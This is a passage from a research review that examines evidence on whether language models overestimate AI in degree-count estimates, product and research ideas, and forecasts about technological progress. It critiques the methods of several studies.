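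The unit is a programme-year, which is one programme at one college and one level of award in one year. The sample had 304 programme-years for AI and 304 for the other fields, from 2022 to 2024. The researchers matched them on year, level of award, region, college size and whether the college was public or private. They also matched them on whether the programme had a record for the previous year and roughly how many awards it had made then.

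The models received most of this information, including the exact number of awards in the previous year and a description of the programme, but not the college's name. They had to return one whole number.

Percentage error doesn't work here, because 209 of the 608 programme-years had no awards at all and nobody can divide by zero. The researchers added one to both numbers and used

error = ln((1 + estimate) / (1 + actual)).

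If a programme made 20 awards and the model estimated 26, the ratio is 27/21, or about 1.29. If the model estimated 20, the ratio is 1 and the error is zero.

On average, this ratio was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for the matched ones, with a 95% interval from 12.80% to 46.32%. This figure is relative, so it could be the same if the models had underestimated every programme but underestimated AI programmes by less. The difference is also small in absolute terms for a tiny programme. If the actual number is three, a ratio 28% too high means an estimate of about four.

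The size of the gap changes considerably with the sample:

| Sample | Programme-years | Relative overestimation of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 neighbouring fields | 608 | 28.47% | 12.80 to 46.32 |
| General computing fields only | 270 | 36.99% | 13.74 to 65.00 |
| Computer science only | 84 | 38.94% | 5.34 to 83.25 |
| AI and other programmes at the same college | 116 | 32.56% | 0.22 to 75.34 |
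| Programmes with a record for the previous year | 462 | 14.57% | 0.28 to 30.89 |
| 2022 only | 146 | 17.65% | −10.03 to 53.85 |
| 2023 only | 194 | 7.69% | −11.36 to 30.83 |
| 2024 only | 268 | 54.49% | 26.60 to 88.53 |

The comparison with computer science supports the researchers' conclusion. If the gap came from poorly matched fields such as web management or technical support, it should have shrunk when they compared AI only with computer science, the closest field, but it didn't. The comparison within colleges makes it unlikely that the gap arises simply because AI programmes belong to unusual colleges, though the interval for that comparison only just excludes zero.

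The results by year are less convincing. Only the 2024 result is statistically significant on its own, and Trabelsi and colleagues say the yearly figures don't support a claim of a trend.

The gap also varied more across models than it did for salaries. It was 91.73% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 73.54% for Mistral-Medium-3.5, but below 10% for three others. For five of the 11 models, the interval included zero. Without Claude and Mistral, the average fell to 18.84%, which was still significant.

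The correlation between the salary gap and the degree gap across the 11 models is only about 0.1. It should be higher if each model had a general tendency to overrate AI. DeepSeek, the outlier on salaries, was in the middle on degrees, and Claude was only slightly above average on salaries. With so few models and such wide intervals, the low correlation doesn't rule out a shared tendency, but the two experiments may well be measuring different things.

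### New programmes and zero counts

When the researchers kept only programmes with a record for the previous year, the gap fell by about half, to 14.57% (p = .0454, just under the usual threshold of .05). In the pool the researchers sampled from, 73% of AI programme-years had such a record, compared with 93% for the other fields.

About a quarter of the sample, 146 programme-years, has no previous record. In these cases, the prompt gave the previous year's awards as zero and said that no record existed. The overall gap is 28% but is under 15% in the rest of the sample, so it must be roughly 85% among these 146. Much of the headline result therefore comes from cases in which the model had no real figure from the year before.

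A programme with no record may be new, and new programmes often have no graduates because nobody has had time to finish. Pairing AI programmes without a record with other programmes without a record is meant to correct for this, but it may not if the records are missing for different reasons. An AI programme could be in its first year, while an information technology programme could have existed for a decade under another code and still be producing graduates. Nobody has checked how often that happens in these data. If it is common, AI programmes would show zero graduates more often than their matches.

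More zeros alone would create a gap, because when the actual number is zero, an estimate can be too high but never too low. The logarithm also makes small overestimates of zero count as large errors. Estimating 5 when the answer is 0 gives the same error as estimating 125 when the answer is 20.

A forecaster who answers "4" for every programme, without reading the name of the subject, can still overestimate AI programmes more than others. Suppose that five of ten AI programmes made no awards and five made four, while three of ten other programmes made none and seven made four. The forecaster's error is ln 5, or 1.61, for each zero and nothing for the rest. The average error is 0.80 for AI and 0.48 for the others, and the difference converts to a relative overestimation of 38%. The AI estimates are too high, but the cause is a failure to allow for new programmes.

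Trabelsi and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the age of programmes contributes to the size of the gap, but point out that AI is still overestimated when every programme has a previous record. When they adjusted for a programme's history in five different ways, the gap stayed between 27.69% and 42.67%. Those adjustments can't help much where a programme has no history, but the point about previous records is somewhat persuasive. If AI programmes were growing quickly, a forecaster who repeated last year's number would underestimate them, which would make the gap negative rather than positive.

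One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the AI boom showed up in graduation figures later than the models' estimates implied. Students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2023, the first intake after ChatGPT came out, won't finish until 2027. Certificates and master's degrees take less time, so if this explanation is right, the gap should be larger for bachelor's degrees than for certificates. This can be checked because the data already include the level of each award.

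The researchers could also separate the effect of a programme's newness from that of its subject by repeating the title swap with degree programmes. They would change "Artificial Intelligence" to "Computer Science", update the description to match, and keep the college, the level and the previous year's number of degrees fixed. A model that was only bad at spotting new programmes would give nearly the same estimate both times. If the AI label raised the estimate, the researchers would still need to find out whether AI programmes with the same history really award more degrees. They could check this against the official counts, which don't have the ambiguity of the wage records.

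## Whether models fill idea lists with AI

The questions in the salary and degree experiments mentioned AI. A request for a new product or research project leaves the subject open, so a preference for AI has more room to show. No study seems to have compared how often AI appears in models' ideas and in people's ideas for the same task. Trabelsi and colleagues' startup lists come closest. Nearly all of them included AI, but nobody gave the same prompts to people.

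There is much better evidence that models' ideas resemble one another. The process that makes them similar could also turn a slight preference for AI into a large one.

### Why models repeat themselves

Mode collapse is the tendency of a model's answers to concentrate on a few possibilities when many others would be acceptable. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) argues that it starts in pretraining. A birdwatcher and a software engineer know different things, so they would probably suggest different fitness products. Pretraining merges text from millions of people into a single set of probabilities that every new conversation draws on. Post-training then combines many people's ratings and pushes the model towards answers that score well overall.

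Suppose a model suggests an AI gadget 40% of the time, a water bottle 30%, a lamp 20% and a backpack 10%. If later training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the AI gadget rises to 53% and the backpack falls to 3%. A second round raises the AI gadget to 72%. But if the water bottle had started at 40% and the AI gadget at 30%, two rounds would have reduced the AI gadget to 23%. Mode collapse like this favors whichever idea is already most likely, so it could make AI ideas more or less common.

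The chat format seems to narrow models' answers. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In the usual chat format, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. When Kwon and Zou removed the formatting that marks a text as a chat, the same models also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

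Models also repeat themselves within a conversation, because each new idea depends on the text before it. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, and people do it just as much. When people and GPT-4o each listed ten fitness products, both added about one new category per idea, out of a possible three. One conversation with a model is therefore about as varied as one person's list. The difference in variety appears when many people's lists are compared with many conversations.

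### How similar the ideas are

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4. The brief was for a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. GPT-4 generated half of its ideas from the brief alone and half from a prompt that also included six successful ideas from earlier classes.

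The researchers used software that represents each idea's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar each pair of ideas was. A score near 0 means that two ideas have little in common, and 1 is the highest possible score. The average was 0.221 for the students, 0.414 for GPT-4 with the brief alone and 0.428 with the examples. The researchers also reanalysed three earlier studies. The models' ideas were more alike than people's in every comparison, although the gap was small for GPT-3's suggestions of new uses for an object (0.190 against 0.172).

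Ideas can cluster around products that people want to buy. When college-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. Students' ideas also tended to score lower the less they resembled anything GPT-4 had suggested.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed five experiments and found the same narrowing among people who used ChatGPT for help. In one experiment, participants had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people working without ChatGPT was unique. Across the five experiments, diversity was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. The users contributed to the narrowing because they often typed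 similar requests, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Deng and colleagues think that similarity scores exaggerate the gap, because models word their ideas more uniformly than people do. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity score of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71. So they sorted ideas by purpose, psychological need and type of product, and counted the distinct combinations. Ninety-nine people produced 208 combinations, and 99 conversations with GPT-4o produced 89. The standardised gap in these counts was a third to a half as large as under one similarity measure, but it was still large. Terwiesch and colleagues had tried a different check, in which a model rewrote all 400 ideas, and at least 80% of their gap remained.

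It isn't clear that newer models give more varied ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most models released after the original GPT-4 gave more varied lists, but their newest model dates from February 2025. Deng and colleagues also tested the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, but looked only at the first idea in each conversation, which is the one that matters to someone who asks only once. Groups of ten first ideas covered about 14 categories for people, nine for GPT-4o and four for GPT-5.6 Sol.

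### Desk organizers, scents and castles

None of this shows that the ideas cluster on AI, and the clusters the researchers describe are about other things. OpenAI's o3-mini had the least varied list of any model that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, and it kept proposing desk organizers. When they told GPT-4o to make a set of ideas bolder, and then bolder again, many of the results involved scents. A castle built from a fan and a brick doesn't obviously involve AI either.

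Measuring how similar the ideas in a list are can't show how many of them involve AI. An AI running coach, an AI laundry sorter and an AI recipe planner would make a varied list in which every item is an AI product, while a list of 50 desk organizers would have almost no variety and no AI.

The product briefs also made AI ideas unlikely, because they asked for physical items under $50. The students wrote their ideas in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so even if GPT-4 had suggested more AI products than they did, the timing alone might explain the difference.

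Deng and colleagues' fitness ideas are better suited to this question, since their categories include apps, wearables and smart equipment. But none of the categories is AI, and smart equipment doesn't always use it. A kettlebell that counts repetitions needs only a sensor and a little arithmetic, while one that tracks a user's form and plans the next workout probably uses AI.

### Research proposals and free writing

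Studies of research ideas have coded content in more detail, but not whether the ideas involve AI. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

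Some of that difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction. The result also concerns how a project is built, not whether it uses AI. For example, a proposal to combine two ways of measuring soil moisture would count as a combination of methods.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models generally propose new methods more often than human researchers do, and rarely propose theory or position papers. At least 99% of one Gemini model's proposals were for methods. The study can't show models shifting from other subjects towards AI, because the areas it names, such as machine learning systems and automated research, are already part of AI.

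A nearly empty prompt is a more direct test of what models bring up unasked. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models, using openings such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models most often produced literature, at 9.1%, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others did. The published results have no separate figure for AI, which could be counted under programming or computer science. Still, if all models strongly tended to write about AI, it would be odd for their most common topics to differ so much.

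Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) kept the chat format in *AI Revealed Preferences* and asked 20 models to write about anything they wanted, 20 times each. Of the 400 essays, 38 were mainly about memory and 28 about attention. Other popular themes included silence, stillness and imperfection. These results are evidence against a general tendency to write about AI, although an essay on memory could be about a language model's memory. The researchers also recorded whether each essay referred to its author as an AI, and a count of those that did would help clarify this. They had no human essays for comparison.

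Wording also affects answers to this kind of question. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked Claude models what they would most like to talk about. One model often named AI under one wording, but its choices were much more evenly spread when the question offered "complete freedom".

Choosing an essay topic also differs from proposing a product. A model could write about silence when free to choose its topic and still add AI to every business plan, because business articles mention AI and essays about silence don't. The free-writing results are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that models fill idea lists with AI.

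### How to count AI ideas

A direct test would resemble the one suggested for the advice lists, with wearable sensors as the comparison subject. A word list wouldn't be enough, so coders would have to judge whether each idea involves AI. They shouldn't know which ideas came from a model, so somebody would first need to rewrite all the ideas in one style. The coders would also need a rule for distinguishing ideas where AI is the product, ideas where it is one feature of the product, and ideas with no AI.

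An experiment as large as Deng and colleagues' would be big enough for one brief. They had 99 people and 99 conversations, with ten ideas each. Ideas from one person aren't independent, and if their correlation on AI content were 0.3, the 990 ideas would carry as much information as

990 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 268

independent ones. If people then suggested AI in 20% of their ideas and the model in 30%, the 95% margin on the ten-point difference would be about seven points either way.

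However, testing several briefs would reveal more than running extra conversations on one. A model's ideas may cluster around desk organizers for one brief and AI for the next, which a thousand conversations about fitness products wouldn't show. The briefs should vary in whether AI is an obvious choice, and a few should ask for policy ideas, since none of the studies described here did.

Researchers could get a preliminary answer from ideas already collected. Deng and colleagues excluded participants who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, so a chatbot is less likely to have written the human ideas. Chen and colleagues' collection includes papers from 71 scientific fields, so researchers could check whether models propose machine learning for chemistry or ecology more often than the scientists did when both worked from similar earlier research.

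Purchase ratings, such as those from Terwiesch and colleagues, are one way to check whether any extra AI products were good ideas. The extra AI might be good judgement if buyers liked those products better than the rest, but it would look much more like a bias if buyers liked them less.

### What the remedies change

Researchers have tried many ways to make models' ideas more varied. The table gives Terwiesch and colleagues' diversity scores, which are 1 minus the average similarity. All rows except the first two show results from GPT-4o.

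| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of models from four companies | 0.763 |
| Random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| A person picks the problem, the model solves it | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 0.698 |
| Plain request for a list | 0.679 |
| Repeated requests for bolder ideas | 0.575 |
| One idea per conversation | 0.452 |

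The pool was statistically indistinguishable from the students, but GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models in it, reached 0.756 alone. Pooling mainly helps someone who doesn't know which model gives the most varied ideas.

Step-by-step prompting asks for short ideas first, then for changes that make them bolder and more different, and then for full descriptions. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared 35 prompting strategies with GPT-4, and this one came closest to matching the diversity of the students' ideas. It raised the estimated number of distinct ideas the model could produce from about 3,700 to 4,700. The table shows a much smaller gain with GPT-4o.

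Deng and colleagues got the best result by combining this step-by-step method with personas. Personas of ordinary people, drawn at random from a large public set, worked better than those of famous fitness entrepreneurs. With 83 participants or conversations in each group, GPT-4o produced 240 distinct combinations and people produced 196. The personas gave conversations different starting points, and the steps kept each conversation from repeating itself. The same steps didn't help people, who produced slightly fewer combinations with them (184).

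None of these studies tested whether a remedy reduces AI content, and there is no reason to assume that more variety would. Pooling can't lower it below the average of the models in the pool. If four models put AI in 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their ideas, an equal mixture will have it in 45%. A nursing student persona might reduce AI content, while a software engineer persona might increase it. Asking for bolder ideas could also increase it if a model treats AI as bold, as GPT-4o apparently did with scents.

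Design constraints look more promising. One that Terwiesch and colleagues used was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope, which leaves little room for a computer.

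## Model forecasts about AI compared with events

A forecast, unlike a product idea, eventually turns out right or wrong. A model could overrate AI by predicting too much of it in forecasts about AI, or by giving it too large a role in forecasts about other things, such as inflation. Most of the evidence comes from questions about AI or about science and technology in general.

### An early forecast of human-level AI

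*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 leading models of July 2024 for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by late 2030. It defined AGI as AI that can learn and apply intelligence across a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Its conditions for AGI included winning a journalism prize under a human pen name and running a multinational company for a year with record profits. The estimates ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12.5%.

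The prompt also gave the models a base rate of 1%, and most of them started from that number and adjusted it upwards. Going from 1% to 12.5% multiplies the odds by about 14. A base rate of 10% might have produced much higher answers, so the estimates don't show how soon the models would have expected AGI if the prompt had given no base rate.

Davide and colleagues point out that the models' median forecast for 2030 is close to the 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 that AI researchers gave in a survey. But the researchers' estimate for 2030 would be at least as high, and probably higher, so the models may have thought human-level AI less likely than the researchers did. It is too early to score either forecast.

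### What accuracy scores leave out

Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which regularly tests models on 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081.

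A Brier score can't show whether a model overestimates AI progress, because squaring removes the direction of the error. A model scores 0.49 on a question whether it gives a 70% chance to a breakthrough that doesn't happen or a 30% chance to one that does.

The October 2025 results separate questions by source but not by subject, so they include no separate score for questions about AI. Subject can matter a lot, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability varied greatly with what the researchers asked and how they asked it. Some scores are also weak evidence of a model's own judgement. When the prompt included a prediction market's forecast, GPT-4.5 nearly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994, and a model that copies the market will overrate AI only if the market does.

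To detect overrating, researchers need separate signed errors (probability minus outcome) for AI and for comparable subjects.

### Models that lean towards yes

Even a signed error can mislead if a model tends to answer yes whatever the subject. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. They turned many of these into questions about whether the advance would happen by a certain date, to which the right answer was yes. They also wrote altered versions where the right answer was no, because the published work hadn't met a higher threshold or an extra condition.

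Their bias index is the share of original questions a model got right minus the share of altered ones it got right. This is the same as

index = share of yes to originals + share of yes to altered questions − 1.

A model that always answers yes scores +1, and one that always answers no scores −1. The table also shows how late the models' predicted month was, on average, for advances that came after their training cutoff.

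| Model | Training cutoff | Yes to originals | Yes to altered | Bias index | Average delay in predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 93% | 91% | +0.84 | 4.9 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 64% | 60% | +0.24 | 9.5 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 47% | 51% | −0.03 | 15.7 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 27% | 30% | −0.43 | 12.6 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 19% | 23% | −0.58 | 35.9 months |
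| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 18% | 22% | −0.60 | 25.6 months |

Every model answered yes at almost the same rate to the original and altered questions, and four of the six answered yes slightly more often to the altered ones. Llama 3.3 answered yes nearly as often to claims that hadn't come true as to those that had, and the index covers chemistry and medicine as well as AI. Someone who asked only about AI would probably still have thought Llama 3.3 very optimistic about AI and GPT-4o very sceptical.

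Wu and colleagues don't report the index for each field, though they could calculate it from the answers they have. If a model said yes to 70% of AI questions and 60% of the rest, and yes was the correct answer equally often in both groups, that would be some reason to suspect a pro-AI bias. Other research may also have confirmed a few of the altered claims, in which case some yes answers marked wrong would be right.

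Another measure of optimism turns out to have much the same problem. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, described 60 situations, such as a person taking an exam, and asked models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. They scored each pair by

skew = success − (100 − failure).

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, between 4.2 and 16.6 points. Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pessimistic.

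The formula doesn't support those labels. It simplifies to success + failure − 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change the score. A model scores +20 whether it gives an 80% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure or the reverse. The paper's opening example is a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which sounds hopeful but scores −15. A positive score means that a model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. The paper also defines separate measures for success and failure, which could reveal optimism, but the headline scores combine them.

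Read this way, the results fit the bias index fairly well. Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4, which were in both experiments, scored +13.1 and +10.0 on skew and are the two models that leaned towards yes on questions about scientific advances.

Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training can change this tendency in either direction. It lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. None of their six subject areas was AI, but subject area explained only 3.7% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained 35.3%. A person who asks a model whether AI will transform accounting should therefore also ask, in a new conversation, whether it will fail to. If the two probabilities add up to 120%, the first is probably too high for reasons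 unrelated to AI.

### Errors on technology questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer to a comparison by subject. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their probabilities were on average 7, 12 and 14 points too high, and the models tended to be wrong on the same questions.

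For a smaller set of questions, Spiro compared the models' average errors with those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

| Category | Models | People before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 points | +0.1 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 |

The models overestimated technology by about 14 points more than the average of the other four categories, which a general lean towards yes wouldn't explain. But people had shown the same pattern, with a gap of about 20 points. The two columns have a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This gives some support to the trend-following explanation. Identifying as AI can't explain why people overestimated technology before ChatGPT, and it isn't needed to explain why a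 model that learned from their writing would do so too.

The evidence is thin, though, because the correlation rests on five data points and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). Without the technology category, the correlation falls to about 0.55. That category had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT and eight from after. It also isn't limited to AI, so a model could overestimate electric cars and space launches while forecasting AI accurately.

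The models also answered in 2025, when they may already have had information about some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason. Such information makes errors smaller, so the models' real bias could be larger than the table shows.

On the eight technology questions from after ChatGPT's release, people's average error was −8.1 points, so they had become too sceptical. Eight questions are too few to prove much, but people have also been too sceptical about AI on larger sets of questions.

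### People have often expected too little from AI

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters greatly underestimated progress and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts by 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Models scored much higher on MATH, MMLU and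 a reading test than participants expected. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

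Experts then underestimated progress in programming. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that GPT-5.2 got this score by solving five of only 15 problems, so the jump may be less dramatic than it looks.

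These misses make human forecasts a poor benchmark for whether models overrate AI's capabilities. If a model had taken part in the programming survey and predicted 25% for 2026, its answer would have been 11 points above the experts'. That would have looked like a pro-AI bias, but the answer would have been 8 points below the score GPT-5.2 soon reached.

### Late dates and old training data

Models may share people's low expectations because they learn from people's writing. Their information is also older, and if that makes them underrate current progress, models with earlier training cutoffs should predict later dates.

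The delays in Wu and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Without Llama 3.3, the delay grows steadily with the age of the cutoff, from 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 to 35.9 months for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 has an old cutoff but the shortest delay, which may be due to chance, because its predictions clustered around mid-2025, within the period the advances came from. Guessing the average date every time would have beaten all six models.

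The pattern could also be due to differences in how far ahead the models had to forecast. Each model's result covers advances after its own cutoff, so models with older cutoffs had to forecast over longer periods, which usually makes forecasts less accurate.

The way Wu and colleagues chose the advances can also make good forecasts look late. Suppose nine similar advances arrive one per year from 2025 to 2033, and a model predicts 2029 for each. On average, the model is right. But a collection that ends in March 2026 would probably contain only the advance from 2025, for which the forecast is four years too late. The collection can't yet include the advances that arrive later than the model predicted.

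The models' predicted dates were closer for AI than for other fields. Wu and colleagues scored each date by exp(−0.1 × months of error), so a seven-month error scores 0.50 and a 13-month error scores 0.27. The models averaged nearly 0.5 for AI and between about 0.2 and 0.3 for most other fields, so their timing errors don't seem to be larger for AI than for chemistry. But this score, like the Brier score, doesn't distinguish errors in one direction from errors in the other. The published results don't show whether the predicted dates were late for AI in particular, or by how much.

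Wu and colleagues wrote one question that tests expectations about AI directly, before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026 the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, and they asked when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, and all six models had predicted a later date. The prompt stated the current score, so the models underestimated how fast AI would improve, not how good it already was, at least on this question.

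The models also predicted the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The best score without tools was 56.8% in April, and the models' forecasts for October 2026 were between 59% and 68%. That date has passed, so researchers can now compare the forecasts with the record. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because even one model's forecasts can be inconsistent. DeepSeek R1 predicted a best score of 64% for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027, although a record can't go down.

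A cleaner test of training-cutoff lag would use a single model. Researchers could ask it for forecasts about AI and batteries, give it a page of recent results in both fields, and ask again. If outdated information makes the model underrate AI, its AI forecasts should rise and become more accurate. If only its AI forecasts rose, and they rose too far, the model would be overreacting to AI news.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

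In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested expectations about AI on a much smaller scale. Three models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs. Half the changes were meant to improve a program's score and half to make it worse. Five models then predicted the new scores, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual scores for the 269 changes that had usable results.

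The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes and explained 49% of the variation in their size (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a change of about 1.2. In their fitted lines, predicted change rose by 0.61 units per unit of actual change for Opus 5.5 and by only 0.21 for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

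A person who has a prediction and wants to know what will happen needs the opposite slope, the actual change for each unit of predicted change. The two slopes multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5 the opposite slope is

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

For Kimi K3 it is 0.13 / 0.21, or about 0.62, and the other three models are in between. So when a model predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the average actual gain was only about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure the models exaggerated the effects. Both results can be true because a forecaster with incomplete information should be cautious, and cautious forecasts fall short of the largest outcomes.

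The models exaggerated harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so neither result amounts to overrating AI. They also didn't expect more from their own ideas than other models did, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

### Mathematics, adoption and productivity

Forecasts about AI's abilities can turn out very differently from forecasts about its effects. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey about AI, asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize.

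Researchers could ask models the same question, but a single outcome can't show that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. They would need to ask about many possible breakthroughs, in AI and other fields, and check whether those the models gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.

AI's effects on firms have been less dramatic than the rise in its test scores. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, most firms used AI, but most executives had seen no effect on productivity. By that survey, a model that predicted in 2023 that most firms would use AI by 2026 would have been right. If it had also predicted that AI would make most firms more productive, it would have been wrong, even if it had underestimated every benchmark score. The executives forecast a gain over the next three years that works out at less than 0.5% a year. Their forecast would be a useful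 comparison for models' forecasts, although executives could be wrong too.

None of the model studies above asked about adoption or productivity, but the institute's surveys of people include questions that researchers could put to models. In the survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. The median expert also expected recent entrants to the workforce to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040. The institute repeats some questions, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a second round of questions about AI's impact on society by 2040. Researchers could also compare how people and models change their forecasts as new evidence arrives.

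### Does AI turn up in other forecasts?

A model might forecast AI accurately and still mention it when asked about house prices or a football league. The studies above offer little evidence on whether models do this. Davide and colleagues analysed the models' reasons, but only for the AGI forecast. The models compared AGI with the internet and nuclear energy, and the obstacles they mentioned most often were ethical and regulatory.

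Wu and colleagues print a few answers about other fields. In one, they asked GPT-5.4 whether a new kind of drug would strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. Its answer was no, because the claim was new and narrow, and the printed part of its reasoning doesn't mention AI. But when they asked it to design a solution, its answer was to fit a statistical model to laboratory data and use that model in a "generative medicinal chemistry loop", in which software generates candidate drugs. The published advance was about how two drugs act on a receptor.

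That is only one answer, but the collection has 4,135 design questions of this kind, and about three-quarters are outside AI. Researchers could compare how often models propose machine learning for problems in fields like chemistry or medicine with how often the published solutions used it. If models proposed it in 40% of answers and only 15% of the papers used it, that would be fairly good evidence that models propose AI too often. Researchers would need to make the same comparison for another popular method, such as gene editing, to find out whether AI is a special case.

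AI is sometimes relevant to a forecast about something else. Wu and colleagues asked the six models to forecast global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027, and all predicted a rise from 2025. Electricity use by data centres would be one sensible reason for this, but the paper reports only the numbers. People also cite AI in forecasts about employment. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about junior hiring, some participants cited AI and others cited the wider economy, but the survey was about AI, which would have prompted them to think of it.

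ForecastBench's questions would be a better starting point, because many have nothing to do with AI. These include whether a swimmer will keep a world record, whether riots in the Philippines will increase and whether a measure of expected inflation will rise. Researchers could ask models and people to explain their forecasts in writing and count how many explanations mention AI. Mentioning AI would be reasonable when forecasting inflation but odd when forecasting whether a swimming record will stand.

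The reasons a model gives for a forecast may not be what determined it. To check, researchers could add a sentence of AI news to the background of each question and measure how much the forecast changes, then do the same with news about another technology. If AI news changed the inflation forecasts more, they could later use the actual inflation figures to check whether it had made those forecasts more or less accurate.

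## Whether models favour AI because they are AI

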